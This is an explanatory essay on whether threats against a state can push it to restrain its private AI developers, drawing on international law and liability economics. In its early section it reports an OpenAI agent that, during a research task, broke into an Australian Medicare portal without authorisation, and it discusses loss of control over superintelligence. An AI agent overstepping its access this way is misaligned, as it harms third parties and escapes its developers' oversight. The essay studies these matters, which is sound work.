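# Whether a Threatened State Can Pass Deterrence Pressure On to Its Domestic AI Developers

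## How is a threat against a government meant to reach a private AI developer?

In AI policy, a red line is a publicly stated limit on how AI systems may behave or how people may use them, with a warning of consequences for violating it. For instance, a group of governments might declare that no AI system may break into a computer without the owner's permission, or that nobody may train a system that can copy itself onto outside machines. A crossing occurs when an AI system or its developer violates a red line.

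No world police force exists to enforce such limits, so states that want others to observe them may have to rely on deterrence. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to punish it, as the threat of prison deters burglary. Against a state, the punishment might be trade sanctions, the loss of access to advanced chips, a cyberattack or, at the extreme, military force. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it harder or less likely to succeed, as a steel door does with burglary.

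Governments normally direct threats of this kind at other governments, and in the familiar cases the threatened government controls the conduct in question. If a state threatens sanctions over a neighbour's missile tests, the neighbour's leaders can call off the tests. Governments have less direct control over AI, because private companies build most of the leading systems. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its home state is the state with legal authority over it (the United States for those three), and foreign governments would threaten the home state over a crossing. But the home state's officials do not ordinarily decide what a developer trains or what tasks it sets its models.

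A developer can therefore cross a red line without any decision by the home state. Managers may decide that a forbidden capability is worth having, or a system may do something that nobody at the company wanted. A threat can deter managers from a deliberate crossing, but against accidents it can only lead them to take more care, such as by monitoring systems more closely or testing them without an internet connection. In both cases, a threat against the home state does little unless that state passes the pressure on by turning the threat into rules, penalties or orders that change the developer's conduct.

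### The Medicare breach of June 2026

An incident in Australia shows how far removed a government can be from what a developer's systems do. It involved OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

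OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

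OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company told the BBC it had learned of the breach only that month. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which handles Medicare payments, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

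Roughly 92 days passed between the intrusion and news of it reaching the prime minister's office, 83 of them before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. For up to 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI had no internal record of the intrusion. For the other 29, it had a record but had not yet told the agency. A legal duty to report could have shortened that 29-day delay, but only better monitoring inside OpenAI would have shortened the time before it had a record.

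Nobody has suggested that the US government ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI did not want it either.

A reporter asked whether a state actor was behind the breach, and Australian officials went on to describe a company research task. Coker, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that the agent "wasn't asked to" get past the portal's defences. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had drawn attention to another case, in which OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, during a company test of hacking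 ability.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He said he had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that day to complain about the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also announced a taskforce, a referral to a parliamentary committee, and urgent advice on whether to involve the federal police. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (quoted in Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

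Within two weeks, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to Australian parliamentarians and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) lists the main plans as a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" for companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. This offence would suit accidents well because it punishes a lack of care and does not require intent to harm. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor.

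All these steps concerned either the company or Australia's own institutions. When Albanese set out his government's response in New York, he did not mention any approach to the US government. It is unclear whether Australian officials raised the breach with Washington through other channels. They had reasons to do so. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues for practical lines of communication with the United States because many plausible AI emergencies involve foreign models and companies.

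No agreed red line covered the agent's conduct, and Australia did not threaten the United States. The breach is therefore evidence of where a government directs its pressure, but it does not test deterrence. Public anger in Canberra also cannot explain everything OpenAI changed, because the company had announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour in the week before Albanese spoke.

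### Six links between the threat and the crossing

Suppose that Australia and its allies had declared a red line against unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, and had threatened the United States with sanctions over any American developer's crossing. For the threat to prevent a breach like the one in June, six things would have to hold:

1. The home state believes the threat. Its leaders expect the threatening state to notice a crossing, hold them answerable and carry out the punishment.
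2. The home state can find out what its developers do, early enough to act.
3. It has powers over them, such as the power to demand information, impose fines or halt a project.
4. It chooses to use those powers, despite whatever it loses by restraining its own companies.
5. The developer changes its conduct, and does not merely change its paperwork or move the work elsewhere.
6. The change makes crossings rarer.

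The Medicare case casts doubt on the second link, because a regulator in Washington that relied on OpenAI's reports could not have learned of the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* accepts that developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' capabilities and behaviour. Australian officials also depended on OpenAI for information. They were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing, twelve days after its email.

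There is at least some sign of government influence at the third link. *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman expected the process to go more smoothly for the company's next model. A government that can obtain changes through talks about a model has some influence over the developer, but such talks do not give it control over every internal research run.

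The sixth link is that pressure must reach the particular practice that produces crossings. It is easy to overlook because it can fail even when everyone complies. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. If a foreign threat had led Washington to impose strict rules on publicly released models, those rules would not have covered that agent, even if OpenAI had followed them fully. When crossings are accidental, the developer may not know in advance which practice produces them.

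Because each link depends on the earlier ones, moderate doubts about each add up to serious doubt about the whole chain. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six would hold would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and real links may hold only partly. For example, a home state may learn of some projects and miss others.

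### Two principals and two agents

Economists call this kind of situation a principal-agent relation. The principal relies on the agent to do something it wants done. (An "agent" here is a person or organisation, not an AI agent.) Problems arise because the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about its own actions than the principal does.

A threat against a home state sets up a chain of two principal-agent relations. In the first, the threatening state is the principal and the home state is the agent. The home state did not agree to this role, and the threatening state cannot replace it with a better agent. The home state may also have a stake in the development it is supposed to restrain, because a successful developer brings tax revenue, military advantage and prestige. The threatening state sees mainly results, so after a crossing it may struggle to tell a government that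 supervised its companies diligently but had bad luck from one that only pretended to supervise them. Punishing both alike weakens a government's incentive to make an effort.

In the second relation, the home state is the principal and the developer is the agent. The home state has better tools than the threatening state, including legislation, inspection and the courts, but it still knows less than the developer, and their interests still conflict. PM&C points to market incentives to develop more capable systems quickly, and argues that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. The problems in the two relations compound, because the threatening state depends on what the home state tells it, and the home state depends on what the developer discloses.

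Australia avoided the first relation by dealing with OpenAI itself. A country can do this if a developer has customers, staff or data centres there, and it then doesn't need to persuade a reluctant government to act. But this approach depends on having leverage over the developer. In the review's second recommendation, PM&C wants Australia to keep encouraging frontier firms to set up research and training there "to maximise leverage" with them. A country with little that a developer needs would have less to bargain with, and might have to turn to the home state after all.

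### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between states over AI addresses a different danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could use the system to dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

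Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or degrading a training run, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes on those sites. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They argue that this is already the default situation, because spying on most companies is easy and above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

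Most of that ladder is closer to denial than to punishment, since sabotage stops the project itself. Sabotage disables a data centre whoever owns it, so an attacker willing to carry it out does not need the home state to find out anything, pass a law or give an order. Only the threats at the top of the ladder, against other assets, depend on hurting a state so that it will restrain the developer.

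Deterrence, however, is supposed to make the sabotage unnecessary, which requires someone to decide to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "states' AI projects" and of a state that can expect "its AI project" to be disabled, although they also observe that powerful corporations are financing several such efforts. Their chapter on deterrence does not explain how a government would restrain a private developer. A company's board might stop out of fear for its own data centres, in which case the threat has bypassed the government. Otherwise the government must stop the company, and every link from information to changed conduct is needed again. Inspections raise the same problem, because a rival may demand them of a state, but the state must then open buildings that belong to private firms.

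The assumption that a state controls its project fits one of the paper's extended examples, a US government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because officials would run the work and could halt it. It fits a private project less well, particularly one whose managers, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, may learn only weeks later what their own system has done.

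## When does international law hold a state answerable for a private company?

A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its ministries, army and police. If officials ran an American superintelligence project, the United States would therefore be responsible for whatever the project did abroad. A private company is not an organ of the state, so the state is not ordinarily responsible for what the company does, even if it is incorporated in the country and employs thousands of its citizens.

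Whether a state is answerable for a company affects what another government may lawfully do about a crossing. Some of the penalties that government might threaten, such as suspending an air or trade agreement, would be illegal unless the home state had already broken international law. The threatening state can show such a breach in two ways. It can argue that the company's act legally counts as the home state's own, which is called attribution. Or it can argue that the home state breached a duty of its own by failing to take reasonable measures against the harm, a standard of effort known as due diligence.

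### Attribution

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) treats them as a statement of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

By default, a state does not answer for what its citizens and companies do. The Commission adopted this rule partly out of respect for the independence of people who act on their own account. The rule is much older than the articles. In 1923, gunmen on Greek soil killed an Italian general who was chairing an international boundary commission. A League of Nations panel of jurists concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the culprits to justice.

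Three exceptions could matter for an AI developer. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise public authority. In the Commission's example, the state answers for a railway company's use of police powers but not for its ticket sales. A developer that trains models and sells subscriptions exercises no public authority. If a statute empowered it to decide asylum claims, it would be exercising public authority when it decided them, and the state would answer even for decisions that went beyond the company's instructions. Chesterman reads the rule as covering AI systems used by government agencies and their subcontractors, including systems that exceed their intended protocols. But a contract to supply software would not be enough by itself, because the company must hold public powers and be using them at the time.

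Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, decided in 1986 by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. The United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for that support but did not attribute the contras' abuses to it, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" for Bosnian Serb forces, but in 2007 the Court declined to apply that test to state responsibility.

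Under the Nicaragua test, a government could be a developer's largest customer without answering for the developer's research. If a defence ministry pays a company to adapt a model for logistics, and an unrelated experiment at the company ends in a break-in at a foreign hospital, the break-in is not the ministry's act, though it would be if the ministry had ordered it. If soldiers ran the model, the state would answer for their conduct without any need for Article 8.

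A state's responsibility is less clear when an agent exceeds a lawful order. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Its responsibility depends largely on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Suppose a government had commissioned the research into medical spending that led OpenAI's agent into the Medicare portal. Australia could have argued that the agent broke in to get the data it had been told to find, and the commissioning government could have replied that studying health spending doesn't require breaking into a server. But if that government had effectively controlled the operation itself, the agent's disregard of particular instructions would be no defence. Chesterman doubts that the control test suits truly autonomous systems.

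Owning shares in a developer would not be enough to make a state answerable for the developer's conduct either. When Iran's state oil company seized property, an international tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

Article 11 applies when a state adopts a private act as its own after the event. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act, but it did treat the continued occupation as Iran's once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. Praising an act is not enough to adopt it. A home state might adopt an AI intrusion by keeping the access open and using it to bargain with the victim. After an accident, though, the state has strong reasons to disown the act, so this exception would seldom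 help a threatening state.

### What a state must do to prevent private harm

Due diligence is therefore the more promising basis for a claim over most crossings. The state is held responsible for its own failure to act, so the claimant does not have to prove that officials were involved in the company's act. Arbitrators applied the idea to privately built warships as early as 1872, in the *Alabama* case.

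The modern starting point is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. This breached every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The judges let Britain prove Albania's knowledge through circumstantial evidence, since a foreign state can rarely investigate on another's territory, but they did not presume knowledge merely because the mines lay in Albanian waters. A state harmed by an AI system would face the same difficulty, because the evidence would be on a company's servers abroad.

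*Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) concerned what a state must do once it knows of a danger. The Court held that the killing of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. It found that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and knew of a serious risk, yet it did nothing to prevent the killing. The duty required states to use all means reasonably available, and a state with more influence had to do more. Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed.

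The same uncertainty did defeat Bosnia's claim for compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. A state harmed by an AI accident might likewise prove that the home state's supervision was negligent but be unable to prove that better supervision would have caught the fault. The Court also confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so the case does not establish a general duty to prevent private wrongs.

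Seabed mining is a closer parallel to AI because it involves commercial companies and a technology with poorly understood risks. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on what sponsors owe. A sponsor does not guarantee that its company will obey the rules, but it must make its best efforts to secure compliance, and a contract with the company is not enough. It needs laws, regulations and administrative measures to enforce them. The standard rises with the riskiness of the activity and can change with new scientific knowledge. (The full tribunal applied similar reasoning to fishing vessels in 2015.)

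If a sponsor meets these duties and its company causes damage anyway, the sponsor owes nothing. The Chamber recognised that victims might then go uncompensated if the company could not pay, and suggested a trust fund for such cases. It also held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general duties, because companies might otherwise set up in the states with the lightest rules.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

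The International Court of Justice brought much of this law together in its advisory opinion on climate change. The Court held that a state is responsible if it "fails to take all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm, not merely because harm occurs. A state is expected to do more as the harm becomes more likely and more serious. The duty applies even before any damage has occurred, so long as there is a risk of significant harm.

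The Court went on to apply this standard to private emitters. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by a network of environmental lawyers, quotes the Court as saying that a state may be responsible if it has not taken "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions under its jurisdiction. The law firm Hausfeld notes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* that this does not change the attribution rule, since the emissions remain the companies' acts and the state's own act is its failure to regulate them. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* finds a similar duty in the Court's reading of the Paris Agreement, under which states must take diligent domestic measures that cover private activities.

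The ICJ's climate opinion requires governments to regulate private companies, which is roughly what passing deterrence pressure on to AI developers would involve. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) points out that the opinion creates no direct obligations for businesses, so the duty can reach them only through domestic regulation. Chatham House also thinks the United States is unlikely to comply in the short term. Advisory opinions are not binding, although courts and governments give them considerable weight.

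### Due diligence and the Medicare breach

Australia would have had a weak claim against the United States over the events of June 2026. Nothing suggests that American officials knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did, and the harm was probably too small. A claim over a second intrusion would be easier to make. Once governments know that a developer's agents have broken into outside computers, they can foresee that it may happen again, and a home state that still required no monitoring or containment would find it harder to defend its inaction as reasonable.

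Even that argument assumes that due diligence applies to computer intrusions. The Court's recent statements concern environmental harm, and states disagree about whether *Corfu Channel* creates a binding duty in cyberspace. In national positions that the UN published in 2021, the Netherlands treated due diligence as an obligation, while the United States and the United Kingdom said they had not seen enough state practice to establish one. A claimant against the United States would depend most on a rule that the United States disputes.

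*From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet any duties of diligence they have over AI by regulating the companies that supply computing power, in proportion to the risk. It focuses on these suppliers because they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access, but it does not argue that international law binds them directly. The rules could include checks on customers' identity, reports of defined high-risk activity and targeted suspensions of service. Such rules would give a home state a source of information other than the developer, although they would help less with a developer that owns its data centres.

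### The stricter rule for space

States can agree to answer for private companies much more fully, as they have in space law. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. The rule was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which had wanted to leave room for companies.

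The 1972 Liability Convention added a duty to pay. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", so the victim's state need not prove fault. For damage in orbit, the claimant must show fault. Launching states include the state that launches the object or procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used.

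Governments pass part of this cost on to companies through launch licences. Under Britain's Outer Space Act 1986, a licence holder must repay the government for claims that arise from the company's activities, up to a cap of €60 million for standard missions. In the United States, a licensed launch company must carry insurance against claims by third parties, up to the maximum probable loss that regulators calculate for the launch or $500 million, whichever is lower. The policy must protect the US government too. If claims exceed the insurance, the law provides for the government to cover up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress approves the money. The company is responsible for anything above that.

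The state is therefore answerable to foreigners for all the damage on the ground, while the company may bear only some of it. The arrangement works because a launch is a discrete event that needs a licence, and regulators can estimate the likely damage beforehand. An AI developer may run thousands of internal experiments, any of which could go wrong in an unfamiliar way. A similar regime for AI would have to define what needs a licence, perhaps training runs above a certain size or agents with internet access, and insurers would have little experience to base prices on.

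### Limits on countermeasures

A breach by the home state entitles an injured state to take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally violate the injured state's obligations to the home state, such as freezing government assets or suspending landing rights, but are lawful as a response to the breach. Under the Commission's articles, the injured state must first call on the home state to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before doing so. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the home state has complied. A state that wrongly believes there was a breach is itself responsible for any illegal measures it took in response.

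A countermeasure must aim to bring about compliance rather than to punish, which creates a difficulty for deterrence by punishment. If a state announced that it would freeze a home state's assets for five years after any crossing, the fixed term would be a penalty and therefore unlawful as a countermeasure. The state could lawfully keep the assets frozen until the home state had stopped the breach and paid for the damage. Where the breach was a failure to regulate, stopping it would mean adopting adequate rules, so a state could legitimately use a countermeasure to press for domestic legislation. This threat might deter less, however, because the home state could wait for a crossing and then end the freeze by complying.

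Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States ordered the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the US response, although it was somewhat harsher economically, because the dispute involved an important principle of air transport policy as well as Pan Am's losses. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate. Heavy sanctions over an intrusion as minor as the Medicare breach would be hard to defend under either precedent.

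A countermeasure must target the responsible state, but it may incidentally harm private companies. The Commission accepts that some may lose business or even go bankrupt. A threatening state could therefore suspend a trade concession that benefits the home state's AI industry, putting pressure on both the developer and the government.

These limits apply only to measures that would otherwise be illegal. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, including as punishment. It can withdraw voluntary aid, expel diplomats or stop exporting chips that no treaty obliges it to sell. For a country that supplies something the home state needs, retorsion may be a more practical threat than countermeasures, because it requires no proof of a breach.

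The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals is much harder to justify. Countermeasures must respond to a wrongful act that has already occurred, so a state could not disable a foreign training run as a countermeasure merely because the run might succeed. A missile strike on a data centre would not be a lawful countermeasure even after a wrongful act, because it involves force. The attacker would need a separate justification, such as self-defence.

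### Which duties would need a treaty?

Chesterman concludes that, without a treaty, a state whose territory is the source of a dangerous AI system has two main duties to other states. It must exercise due diligence to prevent transboundary harm and notify the states at risk if the danger materialises. The duty to notify depends on what the government knows, so it adds little unless developers must report to it. States also have human rights duties to protect people within their jurisdiction from private companies, but these do little for victims in another country.

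Most proposed red lines go further than existing international law, which generally permits whatever a state has not agreed to give up. One group of states cannot bind another by announcing a prohibition. A ban on training a self-copying system would therefore need the home state's consent, at least where the training itself caused no significant risk abroad. So would compulsory licensing, foreign inspections, fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and liability without fault. Chesterman suggests supporting these red lines with another, which would require every AI system's conduct to be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. Otherwise a victim might not know which government to hold responsible.

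A treaty could also settle who may respond when a red line is crossed. The Commission left open whether states that have suffered no injury themselves may take countermeasures on behalf of the wider community, because there was little state practice when it finished its work. This matters for a coalition that wants to enforce a red line against, for example, dangerous training that has not yet harmed anyone. A treaty could send disputes to a court as well. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and China has no such acceptance in force. The court therefore cannot make either of the two leading AI powers defend its supervision of AI companies unless that state consents in a treaty or for a particular dispute.

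## Under what conditions would punishing a state change what a company does?

Even a lawful threat against a home state achieves little if carrying it out would not change what the state's developers do. Economists have studied a similar problem in domestic law, where vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a department store's delivery driver hits another motorist, for example, the motorist can usually sue the store as well as the driver. Economists usually justify this rule by arguing that the party who pays can monitor and influence the wrongdoer.

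*An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Sykes and Posner, 2006) applies the same reasoning to states. When a state pays for harm that an official or citizen caused, the money comes from taxpayers who had no part in the act, just as the store's owners pay for the driver's mistake.

### When it makes no difference who is liable

Sykes and Posner begin with a case in which vicarious liability achieves nothing. It arises when three conditions hold:

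1. The employee can afford to pay for any harm.
2. The employer and employee can divide the liability between them by contract, at no cost.
3. Victims can always win a judgment against the employee and collect the money.

The employer and employee will then divide the cost the same way whichever of them the law makes liable. If the best arrangement is for the driver to bear the cost, because that keeps him careful, a store that is held liable will write a contract that charges him. The victim receives the same amount, and the driver has the same reason to take care, as if the law had charged the driver directly.

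Vicarious liability matters when one of these conditions fails, usually the first or the third. A driver with few savings can do far more damage than he can pay for, and victims may be unable to collect from a driver who has fled. In either case, the store has no reason to train its drivers well unless the law holds it liable.

The same conditions show when threatening a home state would add to the deterrence a developer already faces. If a developer could pay for any damage, and foreign victims could sue it and collect, it would already face the cost of a crossing. But a crossing that shut down hospitals in a dozen countries might cost more than the developer is worth, and a company with no foreign assets might ignore a foreign judgment. On the second condition, a government can shift liability to a company by statute, as it does with launch licences, but legislation takes time and companies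 may resist it.

Sykes and Posner conclude that a state should answer for its citizens' acts only if direct remedies against those citizens are inadequate and the state can monitor them at a reasonable cost.

### Why monitoring ability matters

An employer that can cheaply check whether employees take a precaution can require it and dismiss anyone who skips it, and liability gives the employer a reason to do so. If the employer cannot observe employees' work, and harm can occur even when they are careful, it can only punish them whenever harm occurs. That may have little effect on people who can easily find another job. Others will demand higher pay for the risk of losing their jobs through bad luck.

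Homeowners are also poor monitors of the plumbers they hire, because most don't know what precautions a plumber should take. Domestic law generally does not make the homeowner pay if the plumber floods a neighbour's house, and Sykes and Posner think that making the homeowner liable might achieve little beyond adding another lawyer to the case. Similarly, a government without AI expertise may have the power to order precautions but not know which ones to order.

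Vicarious liability has a second benefit when it falls on companies. It raises the price of risky products, so people buy fewer of them. Sykes and Posner doubt that this works for states, since politics rather than prices usually determines how much a government does. If a home state paid a foreign penalty out of general taxation, the penalty would not raise the price of its developers' products. The argument for punishing states therefore rests mainly on getting them to monitor their developers.

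Sykes and Posner find traces of this logic in old cases. In 1927 a tribunal considered the case of a deputy constable in Texas who had twice assaulted a Mexican consul over the same private quarrel. It held the United States directly responsible only for the second assault, in which the constable arrested the consul and took him to jail. A police force can supervise arrests more easily than street fights, because officers record arrests and colleagues take part in them. Similarly, a home state should find it easier to prevent a forbidden training run that occupies a data centre for months than to catch one unsafe task among the thousands a developer gives its internal agents.

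### Does a state have a principal?

In a company, directors, senior managers and large shareholders want to save money, so the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to supervise employees. Sykes and Posner ask whether a state has a "principal" with a similar reason to supervise its officials. In a democracy, the nearest equivalent is the electorate. But voters can remove a government only at elections, and they care about many things besides their country's legal liabilities. A state also has no board that can dismiss ministers between elections and no investors who can take it over if it is badly run. Sykes and Posner therefore expect voters to do little to discipline governments directly, except on issues of great national importance.

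Sykes and Posner still expect punishment to have some effect. Politicians cannot spend money on their own voters if they have to pay it to foreigners. Trade sanctions hurt domestic industries, which then have a reason to lobby for policies that would end the sanctions. Officials who want to negotiate new agreements also benefit from a reputation for keeping old ones. But Sykes and Posner know of no empirical research showing that bureaucracies try to limit their liability as companies do, and they call the idea "an optimistic conjecture".

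Sykes and Posner expect a government that responds to punishment to choose the measures that serve it best politically, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm. If foreign sanctions fell on winegrowers, for example, ministers might find it easier to compensate them than to confront an AI developer.

Autocracies may not differ much from democracies. An authoritarian government can also want international cooperation, and it may police its own officials better than a democracy if its senior leaders wish to. This is harder when the leader has personally decided on the violation, as Hitler did with the invasion of Poland, because nobody above him can restrain him. A determined president in a democracy could pose a similar problem, although a democracy can guard against it by requiring legislative approval for some decisions.

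Whether punishing a state changes what a private AI developer does may therefore depend more on what the state's leaders want than on its type of government. An autocrat embarrassed by a company's accident might shut the project down faster than a democracy could. But if he regarded the project as his own, the threat of sanctions would have to outweigh his personal interest in it, and other people would suffer most of the harm.

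### Group punishment and internal policing

In "Collective Sanctions" (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson made a more general argument for punishing people who did nothing wrong. His central point, quoted in the press article *Collective sanctions widely realized*, is that an authority might punish the members of a group without thinking them responsible, "simply because they are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the people who are. The authority relies on the group to police its own members because the group can do it better.

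Old English law worked this way, according to *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013). If someone robbed a man in a village, the residents had to raise a "hue and cry" after the robber. If they failed to identify him, they owed the victim damages equal to his loss. Villagers knew one another and could often recognise a stranger, whereas a distant royal official could not.

Group liability can also help reveal who caused a harm after it has happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a Californian case from 1944, a patient was injured during an operation but could not show who had caused the injury. The court let him recover from several of the medical staff, who presumably knew. A state harmed by an AI system has a similar problem if it can trace an intrusion to American servers but not to a particular developer. Holding the United States liable would give American investigators a reason to identify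 the developer.

Punishing a group to change what one member does depends on whether the group can see and control its members. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that deterrence through internal policing explains the punishment of boards of magistrates but only a small share of Athenian collective punishments overall. A country is a much looser group than a board. Its farmers and car workers cannot inspect a developer's servers, so they can only press the government to inspect them.

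People may also resent the punisher more than the offender. In Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021), volunteers played a game in which each decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Punishing the whole group for one member's failure to contribute did not increase cooperation overall. When players could also punish one another, they cooperated less under group punishment than under individual punishment. Most players called the group penalties unfair. The experiment is only a rough guide to states, because a government has legal authority over a company and the players had none over each other. But sanctions would be unfair in the same way, and a government could use public anger at them as a reason to resist.

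The columnist's other source, the Columbia law professor George Fletcher, objects on moral grounds that even if a tribe ought to help a government catch criminals, the government is not entitled to threaten the tribe with mass destruction. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) models an enforcer who chooses how large a group to punish, and finds that self-interest and bigotry often drive the choice.

A threatening state can penalise one developer, the AI industry or the whole economy. If it has long wanted higher tariffs, a crossed red line gives it an excuse to impose them. A home state that expects the tariffs whether or not its developers cross the line gains nothing by restraining them.

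### How large would the penalty have to be?

An invented example combines these conditions. Suppose a developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing a crossing in any year, and government oversight would cut this to 1 per cent. Foreign governments threaten a penalty that would cost the home state $100 billion, and they impose it after half of crossings. In the other cases, they miss the crossing, cannot prove who was responsible or decide not to act.

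Oversight then saves the government an expected 0.03 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. If oversight costs $5 billion a year, including the country's losses from the developer's slower progress, the threat is too weak. The government would act only if the penalty exceeded $5 billion ÷ (0.03 × 0.5), or about $333 billion. Punishing every crossing would halve the required penalty to about $167 billion, so better detection can substitute for a harsher threat. Real governments do not decide exactly this way, and one that feared a single ruinous penalty might act at a lower figure.

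A threatening state could raise the penalty, but Sykes and Posner would object if it exceeded what was needed to make the home state bear the full cost of the harm. If half of crossings escape punishment, that penalty is twice the harm, so a $333 billion penalty would suit a crossing that did about $167 billion of damage. If the likely damage were lower, a harsher threat would only push the home state into spending $5 billion a year on oversight that prevented less than that in harm.

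Very large penalties can also lack credibility. Miceli discusses why the court in *Ybarra* did not threaten each member of the medical staff with more than the patient's whole loss, a threat that would make confessing worthwhile even for the guilty person. The guilty person might have guessed that society would never tolerate such penalties against innocent colleagues. Leaders of a home state might make the same guess about a $333 billion penalty for one company's accident.

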